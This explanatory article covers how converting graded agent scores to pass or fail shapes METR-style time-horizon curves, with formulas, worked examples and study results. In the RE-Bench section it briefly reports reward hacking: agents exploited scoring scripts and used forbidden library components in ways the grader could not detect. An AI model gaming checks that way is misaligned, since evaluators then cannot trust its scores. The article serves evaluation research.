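# Turning graded agent scores into pass or fail before fitting success curves

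## What is a success curve, and where does pass or fail enter it?

A task-completion time horizon measures what an AI agent can do, in units of human working time. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, such as by running commands and editing files. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent's own speed does not affect its horizon. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of that trend has since spread well beyond research, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time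 horizons*, credit it with helping to prompt calls for slower AI development.

METR estimates an agent's horizon from a success curve, which relates the agent's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a human. It fits the curve to the agent's results on a couple of hundred tasks, counting each run (one attempt by one agent at one task) as a success or a failure. Some tasks return a graded score between 0 and 1, and for those METR has to choose a pass mark, the lowest graded score that counts as a success. Binarizing means replacing each graded score with 1 if it reaches the pass mark and with 0 if it does not.

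### From a run to a success rate

RE-Bench, one of METR's task sources, includes a task in which the agent must get GPT-3.5, an older language model, to solve competition programming problems in Rust. The agent writes the prompts and the surrounding software. A script then tests the result on 175 held-out problems and returns the percentage solved.

In an invented example, an agent makes eight runs, which solve 21, 39, 49, 54, 65, 68, 77 and 93 problems. Their graded scores range from 0.12 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.33. If the pass mark is 70 problems, or 0.40, two runs pass and six fail, so the agent's observed success rate on this task is 0.25. The run that solved 68 problems and the run that solved 21 count equally as failures. METR also reports real results as success rates. Its March 2026 note on its modelling choices lists 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on this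 task. METR usually does eight runs per task, though the procedure on its website now gives six.

The other number the curve needs is the task's human time. For RE-Bench METR sets this at eight hours for every task, and takes the pass mark from the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The reasons for that rule, and for the different one used elsewhere, belong to the next section. For most other tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean suits times that differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts.)

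Pass or fail also applies to human attempts. In HCAST, METR's largest task source, people aim for a target score, and Kwa and colleagues use that same score to decide which human attempts count and which agent runs pass. Raising the target would make more agent runs fail and would probably increase the time people need to reach it.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when estimating how long a task takes humans, and treats the estimate as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

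### The curve and the horizon

METR's model of the chance $p$ that an agent succeeds at a task is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero whatever the slope, and $\sigma(0) = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

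The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Each doubling of human time therefore divides the odds by $2^{\beta}$. To find the human time at which an agent succeeds with some other probability $q$, put $q$ in for $p$ and solve for $t$:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{0.8} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

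An agent with $h = 120$ minutes and $\beta = 0.8$ has an 80% horizon of $120 \times 0.25^{1.25}$, about 21 minutes. On the curve, its chance of success is 75% on a half-hour task and 25% on an eight-hour one. The 25% happens to match the invented record on the Rust task. A slope of 0.8 is realistic for the agents in the 2025 paper, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Those ratios correspond to slopes between 1 and about 0.77.

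Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an average over tasks that take humans a given time, so a predicted chance of one half at the horizon can combine tasks a model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

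The logistic shape is used for convenience, and nobody has derived it from how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both the METR curve and a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time to a set of mathematical puzzles. The two curves gave closely matching rankings of AI models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its human baseline and family of tasks.

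### How the fit uses the success rates

METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make an agent's record most probable. If an agent passes $k$ of its $m$ runs at a task, the logarithm of the probability of that record is, up to a constant, $k\ln p + (m-k)\ln(1-p)$. With $S = k/m$ for the observed success rate, this equals $m$ times $S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)$. METR drops the factor $m$, puts in a weight, and adds up over tasks $i$:

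$$\ell(h,\beta) = \sum_i w_i\big[S_i \ln p_i + (1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

The number $n_i$ is the size of the task's family, a group of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. Each task in a family of sixteen gets a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

At the maximum two conditions hold:

$$\sum_i w_i(S_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(S_i - p_i)\ln t_i = 0.$$

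In words, the weighted average of predicted success equals the weighted average of observed success, and the errors have no linear trend in log human time. The agent's runs enter the formula only through the $S_i$, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1, not just shares of passes. If the Rust task's success rate of 0.25 is replaced with its mean graded score of 0.33, the same software still returns an $h$ and a $\beta$. The interpretation changes, because the sum is no longer built from the probability of a record of passes and failures, and $h$ becomes the human time at which the expected score is one half (a later section covers how this affects horizons). Fractional scores don't work in a model of counts, such as the one Nguyen and Fithian fit, where the number of passes follows a beta-binomial distribution and must be a whole number.

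Since two parameters describe the entire curve, results on very short tasks affect the horizon of an agent whose horizon is hours long. METR showed this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. Although this change only improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit occasional failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. For the same reason, changing the pass mark on a few long tasks can alter the slope as well as $h$.

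The likelihood above also differs from the one METR used for its earlier estimates. Until 3 March 2026, the software subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which slightly flattened every curve. Removing the penalty's effect cut the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

### Where the graded scores come from

METR built its suite from three sources, and they differ in what the scoring script returns.

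| Source | Tasks, 2025 paper | Tasks, January 2026 | Human time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | right or wrong |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0 or 1 on many tasks, graded on others |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | set at 8 hours | graded |
| Total | 170 | 228 | | |

SWAA tasks are single steps, such as choosing which of four files probably holds a password. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems with open-ended measures, such as how fast a program runs, how low a language model's prediction error gets or how many problems a system solves. In the 2025 paper, after scores were converted to pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had average success rates of 1.00 on SWAA, 0.58 on HCAST and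 0.04 on RE-Bench.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite to 228 tasks by adding 73, all from HCAST, and removing 15. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Graded scores tend to occur on the longer tasks, as Kwa and colleagues point out, and the evidence is also weakest there. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

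A few graded tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's success curve without the 34 tasks whose contents are public, its 50% horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the agent had done unusually well.

METR has since moved on from the January suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of measurements, published in November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one part of the work, METR's researchers themselves scored evaluations that AI models had designed. Such work seldom has a natural line between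 success and failure, so the choice of pass mark will probably matter more as suites include more of it.

### The model as a relative of exam scoring

METR's curve is a variant of an item response model, a type of statistical model that test designers use to score exams. Such a model gives the chance that a respondent of some ability succeeds on an item of some difficulty. In the standard two-parameter version, respondent $j$ succeeds on item $i$ with probability

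$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the respondent's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty and $a_i$ the item's slope. A steep item separates slightly weaker respondents from slightly stronger ones sharply, and a shallow item barely does. The statistician starts with a table of who got what right and estimates all three sets of numbers from it together. Difficulty in this scheme is whatever the respondents found difficult, and its scale has no natural unit.

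Kwa and colleagues change the standard model in two ways. They fix the difficulty of each task at $\ln t$, the logarithm of its human time, so that an agent's ability is $\ln h$, in a unit people understand. They also assign a slope to each agent instead of each task. With 12 agents and 170 tasks, the standard model has 352 parameters, two of which only set the scale, and METR's has 24. Each agent is fitted separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the earlier agents' horizons. The drawback is that the model treats all tasks with the same human time as equally difficult and equally informative. Kwa and colleagues note that they give up the usual tools for measuring how much each task reveals about an agent.

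Human time is broadly a fair stand-in for difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts human times from agents' results, fitted the standard two-parameter model to METR's 2025 data and compared the estimated difficulties with log human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variance, with each unit of difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times as much human time. But when tasks range from seconds to many hours, the relationship can be strongly linear overall and still bend in places. Nguyen and Fithian used a model that estimates each task's difficulty while letting it depend on human time through a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

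There is less support for giving each agent its own slope. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the missing results, a single slope shared by all agents did better than any alternative METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage over separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. A shared slope also prevents two agents' curves from crossing, which the original model allows. When curves cross, one agent can have the longer 50% horizon while the other has the longer 80% horizon.

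## How is the pass mark for a graded task chosen?

METR chooses pass marks differently for HCAST and RE-Bench because it gave its human testers different instructions. HCAST testers tried to reach a target score quickly, so METR sets the pass mark first and measures how long people take to meet it. RE-Bench testers had eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR derives the pass mark from the scores they achieved in that time.

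### The target score in HCAST

For each HCAST task whose script can return values between 0 and 1, METR's staff choose a target by hand, and that target is also the pass mark. One eight-hour task that Kwa and colleagues describe is to speed up a program that simulates past trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. The target is a 30-fold speedup. The choice of 30, rather than 20 or 50, affects both how often agents pass and how long the task appears to take people.

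These two effects partly offset each other. If METR raised a target and people needed twice as long to reach the new one, the success curve would divide an agent's odds of success by $2^{\beta}$, which is about 1.74 for a slope $\beta$ of 0.8. For an agent that passed half its runs at the old target, the curve predicts a pass rate of about 36% at the new one. If the agent does pass 36%, the task implies the same horizon as before. If the extra work is harder for the agent than for people, its pass rate falls below 36% and the task lowers the estimated horizon.

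The offset requires people to attempt the task again under the new target. METR paid testers bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so testers had little reason to continue past the original target. Their attempts therefore don't show how long a 50-fold speed-up would take. If an analyst changes the pass mark for agents but keeps the old human times, agents and people are measured against different targets.

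Even with fresh attempts, the human time might rise too little, because a harder target excludes weaker testers and the people who still succeed may be the fast ones. Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts partly because they couldn't afford enough attempts to measure how success rises with time. They also thought that many failures had causes that don't apply to agents, such as boredom, missing expertise, or a payment scheme that rewarded a quick guess or an early exit. They acknowledge that the resulting times are probably too short for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

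For some tasks, nobody succeeded under test conditions, so the published human time is a forecast by the task's creator, according to *Think Fast* (2026), which uses HCAST's public tasks to study AI models that answer without written-out reasoning. METR (2026), in its note on modelling choices, estimated that 80% of such forecasts fall within a factor of four of the task's true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of about three. Errors of that size would hide the effect of a modest change in the target.

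### The average score in RE-Bench

In RE-Bench, the pass mark is the testers' mean score. The human time is fixed at eight hours regardless of the pass mark, so it describes the task accurately only if the mark is neither too high nor too low.

Using the testers' average as the pass mark fits the idea of a 50% horizon. If an agent's scores on a task had the same distribution as the testers' scores, and that distribution was roughly symmetric, about half of the agent's runs would reach the testers' mean. An agent that passes half its runs on eight-hour tasks has an eight-hour horizon on those tasks. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench runs, which is close to half, although its 50% horizon over the whole suite was only about 110 minutes.

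HCAST has no such built-in match, because its human times come only from people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also applied the procedure they use for agents to their testers' attempts. This gave a human horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR had paid testers for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, again because of the payment scheme. Still, an agent that behaved exactly like the testers, including quitting early, would get the same horizon.

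The two groups of testers also had different rules on AI tools. METR excluded HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but RE-Bench testers were free to use them. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. If it did, agents' results at eight hours understate how well they compare with people working without AI.

### From a runtime to a pass

Raw scores on RE-Bench tasks come in different units. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that trains a language model further on new data and has to make the script run faster without changing what it does. The raw score is the logarithm of the time the script takes on 1,000 examples.

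Turning that into a normalized score takes two reference points. In an invented example, the script as supplied takes 400 seconds and counts as 0, and a strong reference solution takes 100 seconds and counts as 1. A script that takes $T$ seconds then scores

$$g(T) = \frac{\ln(400/T)}{\ln(400/100)}.$$

Each halving of the runtime adds half a point to the score. Suppose four testers worked for about eight hours and ended with scripts that take 400, 200, 200 and 100 seconds. Their scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The pass mark is the mean, 0.5, which corresponds to 200 seconds. An agent's run that gets the script down to 190 seconds scores 0.54 and passes, while a run that reaches 210 seconds scores 0.46 and fails.

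The choice of reference points doesn't affect which runs pass. A slower starting script or a better reference solution would stretch or shift the scale, but the testers' mean and the agent's score would move together. Taking the logarithm does affect which runs pass. The testers' mean in plain seconds is 225, and at that mark the 210-second run would also pass. In RE-Bench's Fix Embedding task, where the agent repairs a damaged language model, the score is $\log(\text{loss} - 1.5)$, with loss measuring the model's prediction error. The mean there also depends on the 1.5, since the score changes by the same amount each time the distance between the loss and 1.5 halves.

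When few people worked for the full time, a single attempt can change the mark a lot. Without the tester who made no progress, the mean in the example rises to 0.67 and the mark drops to about 159 seconds, so the 190-second run now fails. If AI tools made every tester's script 20% faster, the mark would drop almost as far, to 160 seconds. A median is less affected by one attempt, and in the example it stays at 200 seconds with or without the tester who made no progress.

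METR doesn't always accept a run that reaches the mark. Some agents earn a score by exploiting the scoring script instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspected runs and decide on any re-scoring. One RE-Bench task forbids certain components of a programming library, but Kwa and colleagues saw AI models use them indirectly in ways the scoring script couldn't detect. They judged the effect on their results to be negligible.

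### Full marks, or good enough to merge

A benchmark can also set the pass mark at full completion, without using human scores. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) uses strict completion as its main measure on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim through several applications. It also reports partial credit, based on an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

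Requiring full marks avoids arguments over where to set the pass mark, but a single scoring error can then fail a correct run. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejected good work 1% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect run would fail about 24% of the time. OSWORLD 2.0's designers looked for such errors by having people solve the tasks and by running several agents on them. They loosened rigid checks where they could and otherwise tightened the instructions or removed the task. They also looked for checks that accepted wrong work, such as giving an agent credit for a driving route when the user had asked for a walking route.

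Software developers already have a pass mark of their own. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and the people who maintain the code decide whether to merge it. Kwa and colleagues used this standard in a small test on five issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. Maintainers gave each solution one of four scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | incorrect, needs a fundamental rework |
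| 0.25 | needs minor changes before merging |
| 0.75 | has small flaws but could be merged |
| 1 | could be merged as it is |

Solutions are mergeable at 0.75 but not at 0.25, so any pass mark above 0.25 and up to 0.75 gives the same result. An average score doesn't show how many attempts were mergeable. For example, GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five attempts at one issue. That average could come from one mergeable solution at 0.75 and four at 0.25, or from two mergeable solutions at 1 and 0.75 and three at 0.

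In this test, the pass mark affects which human times count. A contractor spent 93 minutes on one issue and scored 0.75, and that time counts if "could be merged" is enough but not if METR requires full marks. On another issue, a contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25. If the standard is merging, no contractor succeeded on that issue, so it has no measured contractor time. The maintainers needed five and 20 minutes on the two issues.

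Who applies the standard also matters. When several people scored the same solutions, contractors' scores correlated at 50–60% and maintainers' at 88–91%. High correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on what passes, because a harsh reviewer's scores can correlate well with a lenient colleague's even when the first rejects code the second would merge.

A larger study found that experts often disagreed about where the pass mark lies. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real coding issues with automatic tests. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, without revealing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent whose patches maintainers merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted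 rate of 50%. RE-Bench uses human results to set its pass mark, whereas METR kept the maintainers' own standard and measured how often human work meets it.

METR also tried an easier mark, counting a patch as a pass if the maintainers had rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches passed. The easier mark narrowed the average gap between the automatic tests and the maintainers from 35 percentage points to 24, but the two marks gave similar results once METR divided the agents' pass rate by the human pass rate at the same mark.

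### What should a pass mean?

A pass mark is useful partly because unfinished work is often worth nothing. For example, an expense claim that is filled in but not submitted gets nobody reimbursed. A mark also lets tasks measured in different units go into the same curve. A runtime in log seconds and a percentage of programming problems solved can't be combined until someone decides what counts as doing well on each.

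The strongest reason to set the pass mark at human-level performance is that the horizon is measured in human working time. Calling a task two hours long assumes that someone finished it to some standard, and the horizon compares agents with people at that standard. Kwa and colleagues point out that on most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to get than a human-level result in half of the runs. A score of 0.5 also can't be matched to an amount of human work unless someone has measured how long people take to reach it.

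Critics of pass marks can reply that the human standard also depends on a series of judgements. People chose the 30-fold speed-up, the mean rather than the median, and the window of seven to nine hours, and expert maintainers rejected almost a third of patches that their own projects had merged. A pass mark also gives no credit for nearly finished work. *OSWORLD 2.0* added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gave the same result to an agent that made no progress and to one that did nearly everything but missed a final check.

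A pass mark can also be too lenient and pass work that nobody could use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original developer's tests, and it passed all of them in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one solution for each of 15 issues. Four of these solutions had passed the tests, but the staff judged that none of the 15 could be merged without changes.

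All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution mergeable. The average across all 15 solutions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed.

Two of the examples that METR published show that a pass and a fail can differ by only about five minutes of estimated fixing time. In one, the agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It did the same thing as the human version and passed, but its tests were inadequate, its documentation was missing or below the project's standard, and it would have needed about 15 minutes of fixing. In the other, the agent added support for a new kind of type definition to a Python testing library but overlooked the case where users register their own rules.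 It failed for that reason, and the estimated time to fix it was 20 minutes.

The 38% success rate agrees with the time-horizon curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, so one would expect a success rate a little under one half on tasks of 1.3 hours. When a pass required a mergeable patch, the same agent succeeded zero times out of 15, so how capable it appears on these issues depends almost entirely on what counts as a pass. The sample is small, and zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The SWE-bench follow-up covered later agents and much smaller changes. It found that about half of the patches that passed the tests were unacceptable to maintainers, after adjusting for how often maintainers accept human work. In both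 studies the agents had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, which human developers usually get.

Test-writers can narrow the gap between a passing score and useful work, but some requirements are hard to put in a script. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that asks for a good small language model and scores it on accuracy. A model could reach the accuracy target and still be useless because it takes a minute to produce each token.

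The value of a near miss depends on whether someone is available to repair it. A patch that takes 26 minutes to repair appears to save time if writing it from scratch takes 1.3 hours, and a graded score would capture some of that value. If the agent works alone, nobody repairs the patch and it stays unmerged. Even when someone can repair it, the patch may not save time. METR took the 18 issues from an experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI, and it suspects that repairing code that passes its tests is part of the reason.

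## How far does the horizon move when the pass mark moves?

Raising a pass mark turns some successes into failures and shortens the estimated horizon. The size of the change depends on how many runs score between the old mark and the new one, and on how steep the agent's success curve is.

### A formula for the shift

Suppose every run has an underlying quality $Q$, and its graded score rises with that quality. For an agent with 50% horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$, on a task with human time $t$, let

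$$Q = \ln h - \ln t + \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is luck, drawn from the standard logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly heavier tails and exceeds $-x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$. A run passes if its quality is above some level $c$, so the chance of a pass is

$$P(Q > c) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t - c)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln (h e^{-c}) - \ln t)\big).$$

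Setting $c = 0$ gives METR's curve. Any other $c$ gives a curve with the same slope and a horizon of $h e^{-c}$. The 80% horizon is also multiplied by $e^{-c}$, so raising the mark by $c$ has the same effect as making every task $e^{c}$ times as long.

Nobody can observe $c$ directly, because it is a distance on the quality scale and not a number of points. It shows up in the odds of passing. On tasks of a given human time, moving the mark multiplies the odds by $e^{-\beta c}$, and therefore

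$$\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{new}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If a stricter pass mark cuts an agent's pass rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 40%, the odds of passing fall from 1 to 2/3. The horizon then shrinks by a third if the success curve has a slope of 1, and by more than half if the slope is 0.5. This calculation is only approximate when the pass rates are averages over tasks of many lengths.

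Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derive the same curve from the number of steps a task requires. They suppose that a task that takes a human time $t$ needs $N_0 t^{\gamma}$ sequential steps, and that an AI model completes a random number of steps before its first fatal error. If the logarithm of that number has a logistic distribution, success follows a logistic curve in log human time. A stricter standard that multiplies the required steps by $k$ on every task then divides the horizon by $k^{1/\gamma}$. A standard that adds proportionally more steps to long tasks than to short ones raises $\gamma$ and makes the curve steeper. Mertens and colleagues offer this derivation as one possible justification for the logistic curve, and their empirical results don't rely on it.

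If $c$ is the same for every agent, a new pass mark multiplies all horizons by the same number and does not change the doubling time. The doubling time changes only if the new mark changes newer agents' horizons by a different factor than older agents' horizons.

### One agent at two marks

A hypothetical agent with a slope of 1 earns full credit on a task with probability $60/(60+t)$ and at least half credit with probability $240/(240+t)$, where $t$ is in minutes.

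| Human time | Full credit | At least half credit | Half credit or more, but not full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 14% |

If the pass mark is full credit, the agent's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If the pass mark is half credit, the same work gives horizons of 240 and 60 minutes. Both are four times as long, so the two pass marks are $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, apart on the quality scale.

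### The clock has to match the mark

The 240-minute horizon means that on tasks people need four hours to finish, the agent earns at least half credit in half of its runs, so it doesn't show that the agent can finish such tasks half of the time. A fair comparison would use the time people take to reach half credit.

Suppose people reach half credit in a quarter of the time they need for full credit. A task with a full time of $t$ then has a half-credit time of $t' = t/4$, and the agent's chance of passing at the half mark is

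$$\frac{240}{240 + 4t'} = \frac{60}{60 + t'}.$$

The horizon returns to 60 minutes. Half credit was easier than full credit by a factor of four for both the agent and people, so the two effects cancel.

They need not cancel. If people need a fraction $r$ of the full time to reach the lower mark, the agent's matched horizon at that mark is $240r$ minutes. If half credit takes people half the time, the matched horizon is 120 minutes, so relative to people the agent is better at getting partway than at finishing. If half credit takes people a tenth of the time, the matched horizon is 24 minutes, and the agent is relatively better at finishing. Test designers assign credit to checkpoints, not to minutes of work, so credit has no fixed relation to time and $r$ has to be measured.

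The pass mark and the human time must therefore refer to the same standard, as they do in HCAST. It also matters whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on issues from METR's code repositories. Dividing every human time by some number divides the horizon by that number too, so the choice of people can move the horizon by more than the fourfold gap between the invented agent's two marks.

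### When the 50% and 80% horizons move by different amounts

So far, lowering the mark has made every task easier by the same factor. Real tasks differ in how much credit an agent can pick up without finishing. Suppose that on half of the tasks, half credit is as hard to get as full credit, so the agent's horizon on them stays at 60 minutes. On the other half it is 16 times easier, and the horizon there is 960 minutes. The average pass rate at the half mark is

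$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{60+t} + \frac{960}{960+t}\right).$$

This average still has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes, but its curve is flatter because it mixes tasks much easier than average with tasks much harder. Its slope near the midpoint is 0.64 instead of 1, and its 80% horizon is about 35 minutes instead of 60. Going from the full mark to the half mark quadruples the 50% horizon but only slightly more than doubles the 80% horizon.

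Some of this mixing occurs at any mark, because tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for AI models. METR's fitted slope already reflects it. A new mark changes the slope if it makes these differences larger or smaller.

A second distortion arises when only the long tasks have graded scores, as is roughly the case in METR's suite. Suppose there is one task at each of the four human times in the table above, and the two short ones are scored only as right or wrong. Lowering the pass mark to half credit leaves the short tasks' pass rates at 80% and 50%, but raises the long tasks' from 20% and 6% to 50% and 20%.

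Fitting a logistic curve to the new pass rates gives a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, twice the old one. But the slope falls to 0.57, and the 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to about 11, even though the agent passed more runs and failed no additional ones. The cause is the same as in METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6's easy tasks, except that here a change in the results on long tasks alters the curve for short ones. Conversely, a stricter pass mark on long tasks alone can shorten the 50% horizon and lengthen the 80% horizon.

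### Three quality marks on the same answers

Mertens and colleagues provide the clearest data on human time and AI success at more than one pass mark. They collected answers from 41 AI models to 12,078 examples of text-based work, drawn from a US Department of Labor catalogue of occupational tasks. Each answer was a single piece of text, usually under 600 words, so the study covers AI models and not agents that use software. People with experience in the occupation rated about 61,000 answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long each task takes a person.

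A rating of 7 means the answer is usable without edits and meets minimum requirements. An 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same answers at each of these pass marks. In the table, $T$ is the human time in minutes, and the last column gives the time at which the success rate on each fitted curve is 50%.

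| Pass mark | Answers that pass | Fitted log-odds of passing | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 60.0% | $1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} T$ | about 100 hours |
| 8 or more | 49.7% | $0.57 - 0.26\log_{10} T$ | about 2.6 hours |
| 9 | 27.0% | $-0.52 - 0.21\log_{10} T$ | about 0.2 seconds |

Raising the pass mark from "usable" to "average" lowers the pass rate by ten percentage points and divides the horizon by nearly 40. The 0.2-second horizon for superior work does not measure ability, since almost no task in the survey took people less than a few minutes. It means only that the fitted curve is below 50% at every realistic task length.

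The horizon is so sensitive to the pass mark because the curves are almost flat. Their slopes are measured per tenfold increase in time, so a slope of 0.27 corresponds to a $\beta$ of only 0.12. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's 2025 data, they got a slope of 1.08, four times as steep. With that slope, the same drop in the pass rate from 60% to 50% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 2.4. They considered whether errors in the workers' time estimates had flattened their own curves, but a simulation suggested that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference, which they think is implausible.

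Each task has a single estimate of human time, which is used at every pass mark. Workers who estimate how long a task takes probably have ordinary competent work in mind. If so, the estimates match a rating of 8, and 2.6 hours is the most defensible of the three horizons. Minimally acceptable work would presumably take people less time, and superior work more. Mertens and colleagues use a rating of 7 as their main measure because they want to know whether a task could be automated, and the human standard matters less for that question.

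The slopes are nearly equal at the marks of 7 and 8, as the shift formula predicts, but the curve is flatter at 9. Because of this flattening, raising the mark makes progress look faster when measured by task length and slower when measured by failure rate. The length of task, in human time, that leading AI models complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months at the mark of 7, every 2.4 months at 8 and every 1.6 months at 9. Their failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve at the mark of 7 and 3.2 to 4.5 years at 9.

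The arithmetic explains the first of these. At the mark of 7, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in time. The doubling time is then

$$\frac{0.308 \times \log_{10} 2}{0.411} \approx 0.23 \text{ years},$$

or 2.7 months. A flatter curve has a smaller number in the numerator and so a shorter doubling time for the same yearly gain. For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in the success rate at a fixed task length.

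### Benchmarks that publish partial and full scores

Several recent agent benchmarks report partial credit as well as full completion, usually as two averages over $N$ tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses *OSWORLD 2.0*, writes them out for task scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

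The binary score is the pass rate when only a full score counts as a pass. The partial score is the mean graded score, which equals the pass rate averaged over all possible pass marks.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also estimates how long each task takes people, by combining the midpoints of time ranges chosen by two annotators, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours. It sorts its 108 tasks into five groups by these times. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 19.0% of those from 45 to 90 minutes, 16.7% from 90 to 137 minutes, 4.8% from 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the 17 longest. Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate fell in almost the same way, from 20.0% in the shortest group to zero in the longest.

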